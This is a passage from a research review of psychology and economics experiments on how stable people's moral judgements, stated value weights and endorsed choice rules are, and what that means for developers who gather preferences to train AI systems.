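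In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) presented the dilemma results alongside a reanalysis of another team's data, in which 127 people answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire three times. This is a rare case where figures for individual questions are available for both the dilemmas and the questionnaire.

| | Verdicts on dilemmas | General moral statements |
|---|---|---|
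| People | 241 who completed all three rounds, mostly British | 127 people in a different study |
| Intervals | About a week, then another week | About 2.5 years, then about a year |
| Answers that switched sides | 14%, then 12% | 13–20%, then 10–15%, depending on the area |
| Average retest correlation for one question | 0.67, then 0.74 | 0.68–0.73, then 0.73–0.83, depending on the area |

Answers to the general statements and to the dilemmas were about equally stable, although people had far longer to change their minds about the general statements. The dilemma study also excluded people who failed attention checks, while the questionnaire study apparently had no similar check. Both differences should have made answers to the general statements look less stable.

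Other differences favor the general statements. Philosophers and psychologists designed the dilemmas to be hard, while a statement such as "one of the worst things a person could do is hurt a defenseless animal" is easy to agree with, so fewer people are likely to switch sides when asked again. People may have answered the general statements as consistently as the dilemmas only because the statements were easier.

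The two measures of stability can also give different results. Of the five areas, purity had the highest retest correlation in both intervals but the most answers that switched sides. This can happen when people's views are widely spread, because a correlation mainly reflects whether people keep their positions relative to one another. Someone near the middle of the scale can move from slight agreement to slight disagreement without changing the correlation much. The switch matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a person endorses a rule.

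People's new answers often didn't last, though we would expect most of them to if people had changed their answers for good reasons. At both levels, people who switched sides between the first and second rounds were much more likely to switch again between the second and third. In the dilemma study, only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a scenario after thinking about it or discussing it, and these participants made about a fifth of the changes that crossed or touched the midpoint. People seem to have been wavering more than reconsidering, though some may have reconsidered twice.

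### Broader values and political questions

Results for other value questionnaires are more mixed. In surveys developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, people report how much they care about broad values such as security, achievement and benevolence. *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* cites average retest correlations of 0.65 and 0.64 from earlier studies of these surveys, and reports 0.60–0.69 for its own four-part scale after five weeks.

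Those numbers are close to the 0.67 for a single dilemma, but they come from scores that combine several answers. If each score combined three equally good questions, a correlation of 0.65 would imply only about 0.38 for one question. One answer about a broad value would then be considerably less reliable than one verdict on a dilemma.

We can conclude very little from a modest difference in consistency between dilemmas in one study and values in another, because results for the same questionnaire vary a lot between samples. Rehren cites two studies that repeated the Moral Foundations Questionnaire after about a month. Correlations for the five areas were 0.68–0.82 among students and 0.46–0.75 among older adults. The older adults' correlations were mostly lower than those in the reanalysed data after two and a half years, so a change of sample may matter more than two extra years.

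How often people change their answers also depends on the subject. In Converse's interviews about policy, around 35% of answers had switched sides two years later. In Rehren's reanalysis, 13–20% of responses to moral statements had switched after a slightly longer interval. Both sets of questions were fairly general, but most people have probably thought more about cruelty and fairness than about the government's role in private industry.

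### Which level is more stable?

None of these studies allows a fair comparison. The studies of dilemmas and moral statements both report results for single questions on a rating scale, but they used different people, topics and intervals between the two askings. The political survey by Clayton and colleagues comes closest. People answered its general questions more consistently, but its choices between candidates were also more complicated than those questions.

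The kidney studies don't settle the question either, because they included no general questions for comparison. Their rates must also be converted before they can be compared with the dilemma results. If everyone were equally changeable, a 14% departure rate would mean that about 24% of pairs of answers differed. On that assumption, the controversial kidney choices were less stable than either the dilemmas or the moral statements. This may be partly because participants had to choose a patient and couldn't answer "neither".

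So there is little evidence here that people are less consistent about general values than about particular cases, as is commonly suspected, or that they are more consistent. There is stronger evidence that difficulty affects consistency, because the kidney studies varied difficulty while keeping the people, topic and format the same. The departure rate rose from under 1% for an easy pair of patients to as much as 14% for a controversial one.

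This gives some reason to expect a patient to be more consistent about some of the things she wants from an AI system than about others. "Tell me the truth even if it upsets me" resembles the general moral statements, and she might well repeat it a year later. Whether the system should follow that rule when she is frightened is harder to decide, because honesty then conflicts with comfort. If higher-order judgements are like choices between kidney patients, she will change her answer to that second question.

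## Do people know which values drive their choices?

People largely know which values drive their choices, at least when the relevant features are listed in front of them. In recent experiments, people's accounts of what they had cared about matched their choices better than decision scientists expected. People are much worse at noticing influences that never occur to them as reasons, such as an item's position on a table.

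To check someone's account, researchers need to know what weights her choices imply. Suppose that each possible answer to the patient's question has a score from 0 to 1 for honesty and another for comfort. The simplest model multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

value = (w_honesty × honesty) + (w_comfort × comfort)

In one pair, she chooses an answer that is 0.7 more comforting over one that is 0.5 more honest. If she follows this model, honesty counts for less than 1.4 times as much as comfort. In the next pair, she gives up 0.3 of comfort to gain 0.5 of honesty, so honesty counts for more than 0.6 times as much. Further choices narrow the range. Because people don't always choose consistently, researchers look for the weights that make the whole set of choices most probable, usually with a formula like Bradley and Terry's. They then compare these weights with the ones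 she reports. If she says that honesty matters twice as much to her as comfort, her first choice is evidence against that, while her second is consistent with it.

### Influences that people overlook

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the best-known case against self-reports, argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On this account, people explaining a choice look for a plausible cause, using much the same theories about behaviour as everyone else, and may mistake this for looking inward. Their explanation is right only when the real cause happens to be plausible.

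In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected them. In another experiment, students read an extract from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read the description said it had increased the impact.

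Nisbett and Wilson also describe a study in which people read about a fictional job applicant and judged her on several traits. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether she had spilled coffee and whether the reader expected to meet her. For her intelligence, readers' average reports of how each fact had affected their judgement correlated 0.94 with the true effects. For how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14. People who had seen only a brief summary of each fact guessed its effects about as accurately as the readers did for each trait, so the readers seemed to have no special knowledge of what had influenced them.

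That comparison is weaker than it looks. Each correlation rests on only five facts, and averaging across readers removes the differences between individuals, where inside knowledge would be most useful. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the review of earlier research selective and the comparison with observers confounded. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment is about the causes of a decision, when the proper target of introspection is the decision process. A shopper might know that she compared how sheer the stockings were without knowing why the last pair looked best. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that their studies couldn't show that people are never accurate, and said they had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong.

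### Stated weights against fitted weights

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested how well people know what drives their choices when the relevant information is in front of them. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine features, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, they reported how much they had cared about each feature.

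Older studies of this kind assumed that everyone adds up weighted features, so they could mistake someone who used a shortcut for someone who lacked self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts:

- deciding by a single feature
- giving equal weight to every feature that counts at all
- noting which option is better on each feature, but not by how much

The full weighted sum was one of six possible strategies, and only 40% of participants used it. The researchers also tested their method on simulated choosers whose weights they knew, and it recovered those weights almost perfectly.

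Participants chose between homes in two studies and between films in a third. Observers were then recruited for two of the three studies. Each observer watched one participant's choices and answered the same questions about that person, with a bonus for accuracy.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
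| Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for observers | about 0.63 | no observers | about 0.32 |
| Participants who described their whole strategy correctly (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the participants in the home studies based their choices on a single feature, and they only had to name it to score close to 1. Leaving these participants out lowers the averages slightly.

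Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to forecast the results of the home studies. The average forecast for the correlation was 0.44. The highest was 0.80, made by three people, and senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The average forecast for the correlation was too low, but the average forecast for the share of people who would describe their strategy correctly, 36%, was almost exactly right.

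Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a person's report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. By that standard, Morris's participants were aware of their weights. Still, the observers did fairly well with homes, so people could have worked out some of their own weights by remembering what they picked. They might also have relied on general ideas about themselves ("I'd hate a small home"). Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

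People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no measure of personality or ability reliably predicted it. Even questionnaires about how much insight people think they have didn't reliably predict it, so a developer couldn't use them to find the people who report accurately.

These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. Morris's participants were given a table of features to consider and told to pay attention to how they were choosing. The researchers compared weights only for those features, and they shuffled the positions of the options. The patient could likewise report accurately how she trades honesty against comfort and still favour longer answers without realising it. Asking her for weights won't reveal that influence unless length is on the list.

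### How much of the mismatch is noise?

*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) reports lower figures from another set of studies. In its "Knowledge of Weights" method, people choose one of three options 14 times, with six features per option, and then state what percentage of their decision depended on each feature. The average correlation between the weights people stated and the weights fitted to their choices was about 0.5 for homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners, and 0.39 for songs.

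These correlations measure something different from what Morris and colleagues measured. Morris and colleagues tested whether the features each person said mattered most were the ones that most affected that person's choices. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on one feature at a time, to see whether those who said it mattered most were also those whose choices depended on it most. This second test gives people no credit for knowing what almost everybody cares about, such as the cost of a home.

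Fourteen choices also give only a rough estimate of someone's weights. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who followed their stated weights exactly, the correlation was only 0.59–0.65, so real people scored not far below what perfect self-knowledge would produce.

The retest results support the same conclusion. In the first study, 239 people completed the home task twice, a day or two apart. The average retest correlation was 0.76 for their stated weights and 0.47 for their fitted weights. With those reliabilities, the highest correlation we could expect between stated and fitted weights is √(0.76 × 0.47), or about 0.60. The observed correlation in the first round was 0.54, about 90% of that maximum.

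The percentages people stated were more stable than the weights fitted to their choices (0.76 against 0.47), even though the people, topic and interval were the same. This is some evidence against the suspicion that higher-order judgements are less stable than choices, although memory could account for part of the difference, since participants could remember the percentages they had given but saw new homes each time. Cash and Oppenheimer calculate that the fitted weights of perfectly consistent choosers would have correlated at about 0.75, and they attribute much of the shortfall to people applying their preferences inconsistently.

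Stated weights were also useful for prediction. Those from the first day predicted 81.5% of the second day's choices, compared with 83.6% for the fitted weights. Both predictions used the earlier choices to establish which level of each feature a person liked best, so the 81.5% was not achieved with stated weights alone.

People who know how they choose may still not like the result. In the song study, people picked one of three songs from descriptions and later listened to all of them. Only 40% gave their highest rating to the song they had picked, compared with the roughly one third expected from picking at random.

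### When the accurate answer is unflattering

People may want to believe that honesty, generosity and fairness influence their choices more than these values actually do. This is less likely with something like caring about kitchens, which few people are ashamed of.

In *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, Carlson and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,191 people. They compared how much participants said they wanted various outcomes, including benefits to others, with the preferences their choices revealed. Participants' reports correlated strongly with their choices and were more accurate than observers' guesses. When the experimenters shifted people's social preferences, the reports changed accordingly, which would be unlikely if people were repeating a fixed story about themselves.

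The bias appeared in people whose motives departed from their own standards. They tended to distort how much they wanted to help others. This matters for meta-preferences because people with this gap are the ones who most need to tell a system about it. If the patient thinks she ought to prefer honesty but keeps choosing comfort, her description of her choices is more suspect than that of someone who is content with theirs.

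The only direct evidence here from moral choices comes from an appendix to the repeated-choice kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. At the end of the fifth session, participants scored how strongly each of eight features had influenced them, from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor". The researchers compared these scores with each feature's importance in a model of the person's choices. Surprisingly, the mismatch was largest in the two groups with the most stable answers. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people used very few features but named more as relevant.

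The statistical evidence is weak. At most 132 people answered, in four groups, and the test for any difference among the groups gave H(3) = 7.69. The paper reports this as p = 0.05, but the value is about 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The groups didn't differ significantly when participants ranked the features (p = 0.65) or described their strategy in writing (p = 0.25).

The scoring method could also have created the pattern. Suppose someone decides entirely by years of life gained, gives that feature the top score of 3, and gives the other seven a 1. Her scores convert to a share of 3 out of 10, or 30%, for years of life, while its share in the model is 100%. She looks badly mistaken even though she has identified the most important feature. The error can't be as large for someone who really uses many features.

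The mismatch, if it is real, could have causes other than a failure of introspection. The groups with stable answers had been simplifying how they chose, so they may have been remembering features they used in the first session. They may also have named features they thought should count.

### How I choose and how I should choose

That last possibility arises because stated weights are ambiguous. When a person says how much weight she gives honesty, she may mean how much it affects her choices (a descriptive weight) or how much she thinks it should (a normative weight). Her choices can disprove her statement only if she meant the descriptive weight.

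The studies with high correlations asked for descriptive weights. Cash and Oppenheimer asked participants to recall the weights they had used, not to say how important each feature seemed now. Morris and colleagues did ask which strategies people *should* use, but left those answers out of their analysis. So we can't cite a correlation of 0.8 to show that people are right about how much honesty ought to count. Researchers can still test whether a normative weight is stable, stays the same when the question is reworded, and fits the person's other principles.

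A single number may also be the wrong form for such a judgement. The patient might want complete honesty about anything that affects a decision but care little about it otherwise, and no fixed weight for honesty expresses that. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people about how kidneys should be allocated. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum would miss, and four changed their opinions during the interview.

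Even a simple weight has no clear meaning without a range. Cash and Oppenheimer calculate a feature's fitted weight from the gap in value between its best and worst levels:

weight of a feature = 100 × (its gap) / (sum of the gaps for all features)

If the gaps are 6 points for honesty, 3 for comfort and 1 for brevity, honesty gets 60% of the weight and comfort 30%. If the developer then removes the most dishonest answers, reducing the gap for honesty to 2, honesty falls to 33% and comfort rises to 50%, although the patient values each answer as before. So when the patient says that honesty matters twice as much as comfort, the developer needs to know whether she is comparing the truth with a lie or a full answer with a slightly vague one.

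A developer who only wants to predict which answer a patient will pick needs descriptive weights, which measure how much each value actually affects her choices. These can be estimated from her comparisons between answers, so asking her for them is useful mainly when there are few comparisons. A developer who is assigning points in a rubric needs normative weights, which measure how much each value should count in her view, because the points determine what the system learns to do. If the patient describes her habits and the developer mistakes them for her ideals, training will reinforce any habits she wants to change.

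It would be safer to ask a person separately how much honesty affected her choices and how much it should have. Her description of her choices still matters when she asks for a change relative to them, such as "be a bit more honest than the answers I pick". If she overestimates how honest those answers are, the system could follow her request and still be less honest than she wants. Because people may distort their descriptions when they fall short of their own standards, the developer should use her choices to estimate how honest her answers are, and ask her how honest she wants the system to be.

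## When a principle and a choice conflict, which do people give up?

In some experiments people mostly give up the choice, in others they mostly give up the principle, and in many cases they keep both. The outcome depends on the principle, how the researchers present the conflict and whose answers they count.

A developer could show the patient that she says she wants the plain truth but picked the reassuring answer in eight comparisons out of ten, then ask which she stands by. She might decide that the eight choices were lapses, or that she had never really meant what she said. Economists have run similar experiments since the 1960s, using rules for choosing between gambles. People often break the basic rules of rational choice, and the economists wanted to know whether they do so by accident, in which case the rules may still describe how they want to choose, or on purpose, in which case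 the rules are the wrong standard for them.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, call a violation of a rule a mistake if the person would not have made it knowing that it broke the rule. A violation is intentional if the person stands by it even with that knowledge. The statistician Leonard Savage once broke a rule of his own theory and thought he had made a mistake. He reversed his choice and wrote in 1954, "I have corrected an error."

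### Rules for consistent choice

Economists call these rules axioms. One of them, transitivity, requires that if you choose A over B and B over C, you also choose A over C. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it with gambles like these:

- A: a 60% chance of $6 and a 40% chance of $20
- B: a 30% chance of 50 cents and a 70% chance of $11
- C: $8 for certain

If someone picks A over B, B over C and then C over A, no set of scores can describe their choices, because A would have to score both higher and lower than C. A reward model built on the Bradley–Terry formula has to treat one of the three choices as noise.

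Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the rule that the presence of an option you don't choose shouldn't affect your choice among the others. The diner who switches from apple pie to blueberry on hearing about the cherry pie breaks this rule. In the experiment, one question offered a 40% chance of $6 or a 20% chance of $10, and another added a 20% chance of $7. The $7 gamble is plainly worse than the $10 gamble, but it can make the $10 gamble look attractive by comparison. Someone who prefers the $6 gamble out of two but the $10 gamble out of three breaks the rule. Similarly, adding a clumsy reassuring answer might make a well-written reassuring answer look better to the patient than it did beside the blunt answer alone.

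Nielsen and Rehbeck tested four more rules:

- Consistency: make the same choice whenever the same two gambles come up.
- Dominance (in full, first-order stochastic dominance): choose the gamble that gives you the better chance of winning more, whatever amount you take as "more".
- Independence: if you prefer one gamble to another, keep that preference when both come with the same chance of getting some third gamble instead.
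- Branch independence: if two gambles share an outcome with the same probability, don't change your preference when a different outcome replaces it in both.

Anyone who endorses the consistency rule as a principle is saying that they want to give the same answer on a retest.

### A paid test

Agreeing with a sensible-sounding rule has no consequences by itself, so Nielsen and Rehbeck tied participants' pay to their decisions about rules. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, who knew that one randomly selected decision would determine their pay. Participants first saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles with prizes of up to $30. They decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to make it themselves. If someone selected transitivity and that decision counted for payment, they would choose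 between A and B and between B and C, and the rule would determine the choice between A and C.

This comes closer to measuring a meta-preference than the retest studies did, because participants decided whether a rule should override choices they had not yet made. The researchers also offered a reversed version of each rule, called a control axiom, to catch people who would agree to anything. Under reversed transitivity, someone who chose A over B and B over C would get C rather than A.

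Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, which the researchers had picked to produce as many rule violations as possible. Finally, they saw every conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices, with a neutral note explaining which choice would have followed the rule. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Rule | Endorsed the rule | Endorsers who broke it at least once | Violations where they changed the choice | Violations where they dropped the rule | Violations they left standing |
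|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Consistency | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| All six | about 85% | – | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six reversed | about 10% | – | 20% | 35% | 33% |

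The last three columns leave out a few violations, in most of which participants changed their choices but still broke the rule. The rates of rule-breaking can't be compared fairly between rules, because participants had four chances to break dominance and only one to break branch independence.

Most participants (65%) never selected a reversed rule, so they were not agreeing to everything. But people who endorsed a rule were no more likely to follow it. Endorsers broke the rules 30% of the time and everyone else 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

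When participants settled a conflict, they usually changed the choice. They did this in 47% of violations and dropped the rule in only 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the changed choices as mistakes. Participants were more likely to drop the rule when it was one of the reversed rules, so they weren't simply deferring to whatever rule they were shown.

Participants left over a third of the conflicts between their rules and their choices unresolved. Tiredness may be one reason, since they left 31% unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last. That increase could be due to chance, but in a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost $1, the share rose from 33% to 65%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Participants in the laboratory could also skip a conflict without doing anything, but people still left 40% of conflicts unresolved in an online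 version that required an active answer about both the rule and the choices.

That online version, with 500 participants, tested only independence, and its results support the rule less strongly. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of violations and dropped the rule in 24%. Participants who had selected reversed independence, a rule that makes no sense, were just as willing to change their choices to fit it. They did so in 31% of violations and dropped the rule in 22%.

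Siding with the rule was not a sign of careful thought either. Participants also took a cognitive reflection test, which uses puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the rule in 36% of violations and dropped the independence rule in 17%, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. This is only a correlation, but it gives developers a reason to hesitate before assuming that a person who defers to her own rule has thought harder than one who abandons it.

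One participant remarked that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make. Similarly, in the kidney studies, people changed their answers most often when the two patients' scores were close. If two gambles seem about equally good to someone, they give up very little by switching to the one that fits the rule, so the switch is weak evidence that they care more about the rule than the choice.

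### Two rules out of six

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data and ran a new experiment. The original analysis had treated each violation as separate evidence, although one person could commit several, and had given more weight to rules with more test questions. Bayle and colleagues instead calculated the share of each rule's violations that each person corrected by changing their choices. They then tested whether people corrected violations of a rule more often than violations of its reverse.

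The six rules still passed this test when pooled, but only transitivity and irrelevant alternatives passed it individually. Bayle and colleagues conclude that people see violations as mistakes only for those two rules. That is too strong for at least one other rule, consistency, because participants corrected 79% of their violations of it and none of them dropped it. The comparison for consistency failed because only 5% of participants had selected the reversed version, which left almost nobody for comparison.

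The evidence for treating dominance and independence as exceptions is better, since people left almost half of those violations unchanged even after an explanation. The paper gives two possible reasons. People may reject the rule once they see what it requires, or they may not understand how their choices broke it. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involve combining probabilities, which makes violations harder to see.

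One of the dominance questions shows how hard. It offered these two gambles:

| | Lowest prize | Middle prize | Highest prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 10% chance of $1.25 | 5% chance of $9 | 85% chance of $9.75 |
| Gamble B | 5% chance of $1.25 | 5% chance of $1.50 | 90% chance of $9.75 |

Gamble B is gamble A with two improvements: half of the 10% chance of $1.25 becomes a chance of $1.50, and the 5% chance of $9 becomes a chance of $9.75. A looks better because its middle prize is much larger. Choosing A costs only 5 cents on average, so participants had little reason to go back and fix it, but the low stakes can't be the whole explanation. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix, endorsers corrected the wrong choice in 20 of 59 cases on this question, but in only 8 of 32 on another dominance question, where the wrong choice cost about $1.36 on average.

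Bayle and colleagues recruited 451 people online for their new experiment and tested only the irrelevant alternatives rule, one of the two that had held up. They registered their plan in advance and changed some of the gambles so that each violation had one obvious fix.

| | Laboratory (2022) | Online replication |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the rule | 83% | 78% |
| Endorsed the reversed rule | 12% | 51% |
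| Average share of violations corrected to fit the rule | 71% | 21% |
| Average share corrected to fit the reversed rule | 17% | 7% |

All the main results held. People who endorsed the rule again broke it about as often as others (18% against 19%), and people corrected more violations of the real rule than of the reversed one. But the effects were much smaller, with the gap in corrections falling from about 1.3 standard deviations to about 0.5. People left most violations uncorrected, even those of the real rule.

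The 51% who endorsed the reversed rule are a bigger problem. Since 78% and 51% add up to 129%, at least 29% of participants must have endorsed both a rule and its opposite. Suppose everyone who understood the question chose the real rule and refused the reversed one, and everyone else was equally likely to accept either. Then only 27% understood (78 minus 51), compared with 71% in the laboratory. This model is as crude as Converse's "black and white" model, and it doesn't count anyone who understood the rule and rejected it. Still, it suggests that many of the online endorsements were non-attitudes. A developer who asked only about sensible principles would have recorded 78% support and had no way to detect this.

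### When people mean to break the rule

Including the reversed rules has a drawback. Beside a rule that says to take the option you like less, almost any ordinary rule looks wise. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that this and other features of the original design had made the axioms look more appealing than they are. They tested dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence at the University of Bonn, with 237 people in the main experiment, and made several changes:

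- They left out the reversed and meaningless rules.
- They called each rule a "choice assistant" rather than a "decision rule", which sounds more like something one ought to obey.
- They used gambles that give people a reason to break the rules, such as avoiding regret.
- They let participants review all their choices under a rule together, whether or not they had broken it.
- They counted everyone's behaviour, including that of people who had never endorsed the rule.

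One of their questions shows how regret can compete with dominance. A random draw decides which column applies:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20% chance of €30. Gamble 1 has a 42% chance of €9 and Gamble 2 only 38%, so dominance favours Gamble 1. But if the last column comes up, someone who took Gamble 1 gets nothing and knows Gamble 2 would have paid €30. A person who dreads that outcome might choose Gamble 2 on purpose. In an earlier study with smaller prizes, 42% of people chose Gamble 2.

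Endorsement was lower than in Ohio and varied more between rules: 83% for dominance, 68% for transitivity, 54% for consistency and 40% for branch independence. Because Herweg and colleagues changed several things at once, and described some rules more precisely, we can't say how much of the drop came from removing the reversed rules. Endorsement again predicted behaviour poorly, since people broke rules they had endorsed in 41% of cases and rules they had not endorsed in 39%.

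Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing and following the rule, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Each case was one person's behaviour under one rule. About a quarter of the cases fitted one of these definitions, and nearly 70% of those were intentional. In most of the other cases the person had never broken the rule, and in about 16% of all cases the behaviour was too mixed to classify.

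Much of the apparent conflict with the earlier finding comes from whom the researchers counted. They counted someone as an intentional violator if she never endorsed transitivity, broke it and then changed nothing. That may be right, since she saw the rule and declined it twice. But a violation could count as a mistake only if the person changed something, so she would also have been counted as an intentional violator if she had clicked through the last part of the experiment without reading it. Either way, she had no principle that conflicted with her choice.

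When Herweg and colleagues left out people who had not endorsed the rule at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule. The results are then roughly comparable with those from Ohio. The table shows the share of conflicts in which people dropped the rule, counting only conflicts they settled by giving up either the rule or the choice.

| Rule | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues |
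|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 42% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 7% | 43% |
| Consistency | 0% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 0% | 63% |

The Ohio figures count individual violations, while the Bonn figures count each person once per rule, and some numbers are small (12 settled conflicts for branch independence in Ohio). Even so, the order of the rules is almost reversed between the two. People in Ohio gave up dominance more readily than the other three rules, while people in Bonn held on to it most firmly. These results don't support a general claim that people put principles before choices, or even a fixed ranking of principles by how firmly people hold them.

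Differences between the gambles may explain part of the reversal. Herweg and colleagues showed their questions to another 112 people in the plain format used in Ohio, which doesn't show what the other gamble would have paid. Nobody broke dominance, because the better gamble was now obvious. In Ohio, with the same format but gambles like the 5-cent example, 85% of those who endorsed dominance broke it. For the other three rules, the share of violations that were intentional was about the same in the plain format, so the Bonn experiment's display of possible regrets probably wasn't why people rejected those rules.

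### Arguments, and choices side by side

Other researchers have tried to persuade people. The best-known attempts concern independence and problems devised by the economist Maurice Allais. A question from the Ohio experiment has a similar structure. Most people would understand preferring a certain $10 to an 80% chance of $13.50. Dividing both chances by four gives a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. Independence requires anyone who preferred the $10 before to prefer it again, but the $10 is no longer certain, and the larger prize becomes more tempting.

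*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews two experiments that Slovic and Tversky published in 1974. In one, participants answered an Allais problem, read an argument for the opposite answer and then chose again. Most had broken the independence rule at first, and few changed their minds. In the other, participants read arguments for and against the rule before choosing. They found the argument against it more convincing, yet most then obeyed the rule in the Allais problem. So people sometimes break a rule they accept, and sometimes follow one they say they find unpersuasive.

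The experiment in which people chose again had only 29 participants, and their choices were hypothetical. Herweg and colleagues report that Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated it to modern standards and also found that people often kept choices that broke the rule after reading the case against those choices. This fits the weak support for independence in the Ohio data.

Discussion has had more effect. In 1968 the decision theorist Kenneth MacCrimmon spent about half an hour discussing several axioms with business executives, and by the end most of their choices fitted the axioms. Benjamin and colleagues note that later researchers worried the conversation itself had pushed the executives to agree. Explaining an axiom thoroughly puts more pressure on people to accept it, but researchers who explain too little can't tell whether people have rejected the axiom or misunderstood it.

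Benjamin and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by never stating a rule. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement and presented the same choice in several forms. For example, one version showed an investment as two gambles in a row, and another showed only the final probabilities. When a student's answers differed between versions, the researchers showed both answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. They also broke independence down into small steps, each simple enough that the case for consistency was obvious.

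Students revised 46% of the inconsistent pairs so that they matched. They changed answers that already agreed only 1.9% of the time, so being asked to reconsider was not enough to make them revise. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of the possible total at the start of the first session to 8.4% at the end of the second. Violations of transitivity fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

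One of the small steps, that having turned down a safe investment earlier shouldn't affect a later choice, was an exception. Students broke it about as often at the end (14.2%) as at the start (13.9%). Regret may again be the reason, since someone who has given up a safe return may judge later results against it. But Benjamin and colleagues tested one specific model of this kind and did not find the shift towards riskier choices that it predicted.

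When the students changed an answer, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake, and 38% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. By their own account, in the second group of cases they had formed a new preference during the experiment rather than recovered one they already held.

Reconsidering made people's answers only a little more repeatable a few weeks later. Among students who saw the same amounts of money in both sessions, agreement between sessions rose from 72.5% for first answers to 77.7% for final ones. If reconsidering brought people closer to a settled preference, the rise should have been much larger. The procedure had a far greater effect on how well people's answers fit together within each session.

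### From gambles to honesty

These experiments provide direct evidence about people's principles for their own choices, but transitivity and consistency are unusual principles because they only require that choices fit together, whatever the person wants. Someone could satisfy both by always picking the reassuring answer or by always picking the blunt one.

This affects how easily a person can break a rule by accident. You have to compare three choices, perhaps made several minutes apart, to notice a violation of transitivity, whereas the patient may only need to read an answer to notice that it is softer than the truth. Her violations are less likely to be oversights, so the 47% that Nielsen and Rehbeck count as mistakes may be too high for her. But some departures from honesty are hard to spot, such as an answer that leaves out a statistic she doesn't know exists, and she might readily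 correct those once someone pointed them out.

Honesty also competes with things she cares about, including comfort. Few people have a reason to want circular preferences, but they might well have a reason to avoid regret, and the one step Benjamin's students kept breaking was the one most closely related to regret. If that pattern extends to moral principles, people will give up a principle more readily when the choice that breaks it serves another value. None of these studies tested this with moral principles, where even the order in which people see the rule and the case may influence which one they revise.

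A similar caution applies to the weak link between endorsing a rule and following it. The link was weak in Ohio, in the online replication and in Bonn, but the researchers had mostly chosen gambles that tempt people to break the rules. In ordinary choices, where a rule is easier to follow, people who endorse it might follow it more often than people who don't. For the patient, this means only that her saying she wants the truth is little evidence that she will choose it when comfort is most tempting.

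Participants in the experiments could keep or drop a rule but couldn't rewrite it, an option that matters a great deal for moral principles. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that someone may reasonably keep a general rule while departing from it in a particular case, and some of the conflicts their participants left unresolved may have been such exceptions. The patient might keep "tell me the truth" and stand by her eight reassuring choices because she made them all late at night and thinks she can wait until morning for the truth.

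A developer could show her the rule and her choices together before deciding how much weight a system should give each. She could then change the choices, drop the rule, keep both, or add a condition to the rule. The developer could include a few pairs that already fit the rule, as Benjamin and colleagues did, to see whether she revises whatever she is shown. A reversed rule, such as "comfort me even if it means misleading me", would be a less useful check than it was for gambles, since some patients might sincerely want it.

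## How easily do people change their judgements about values?

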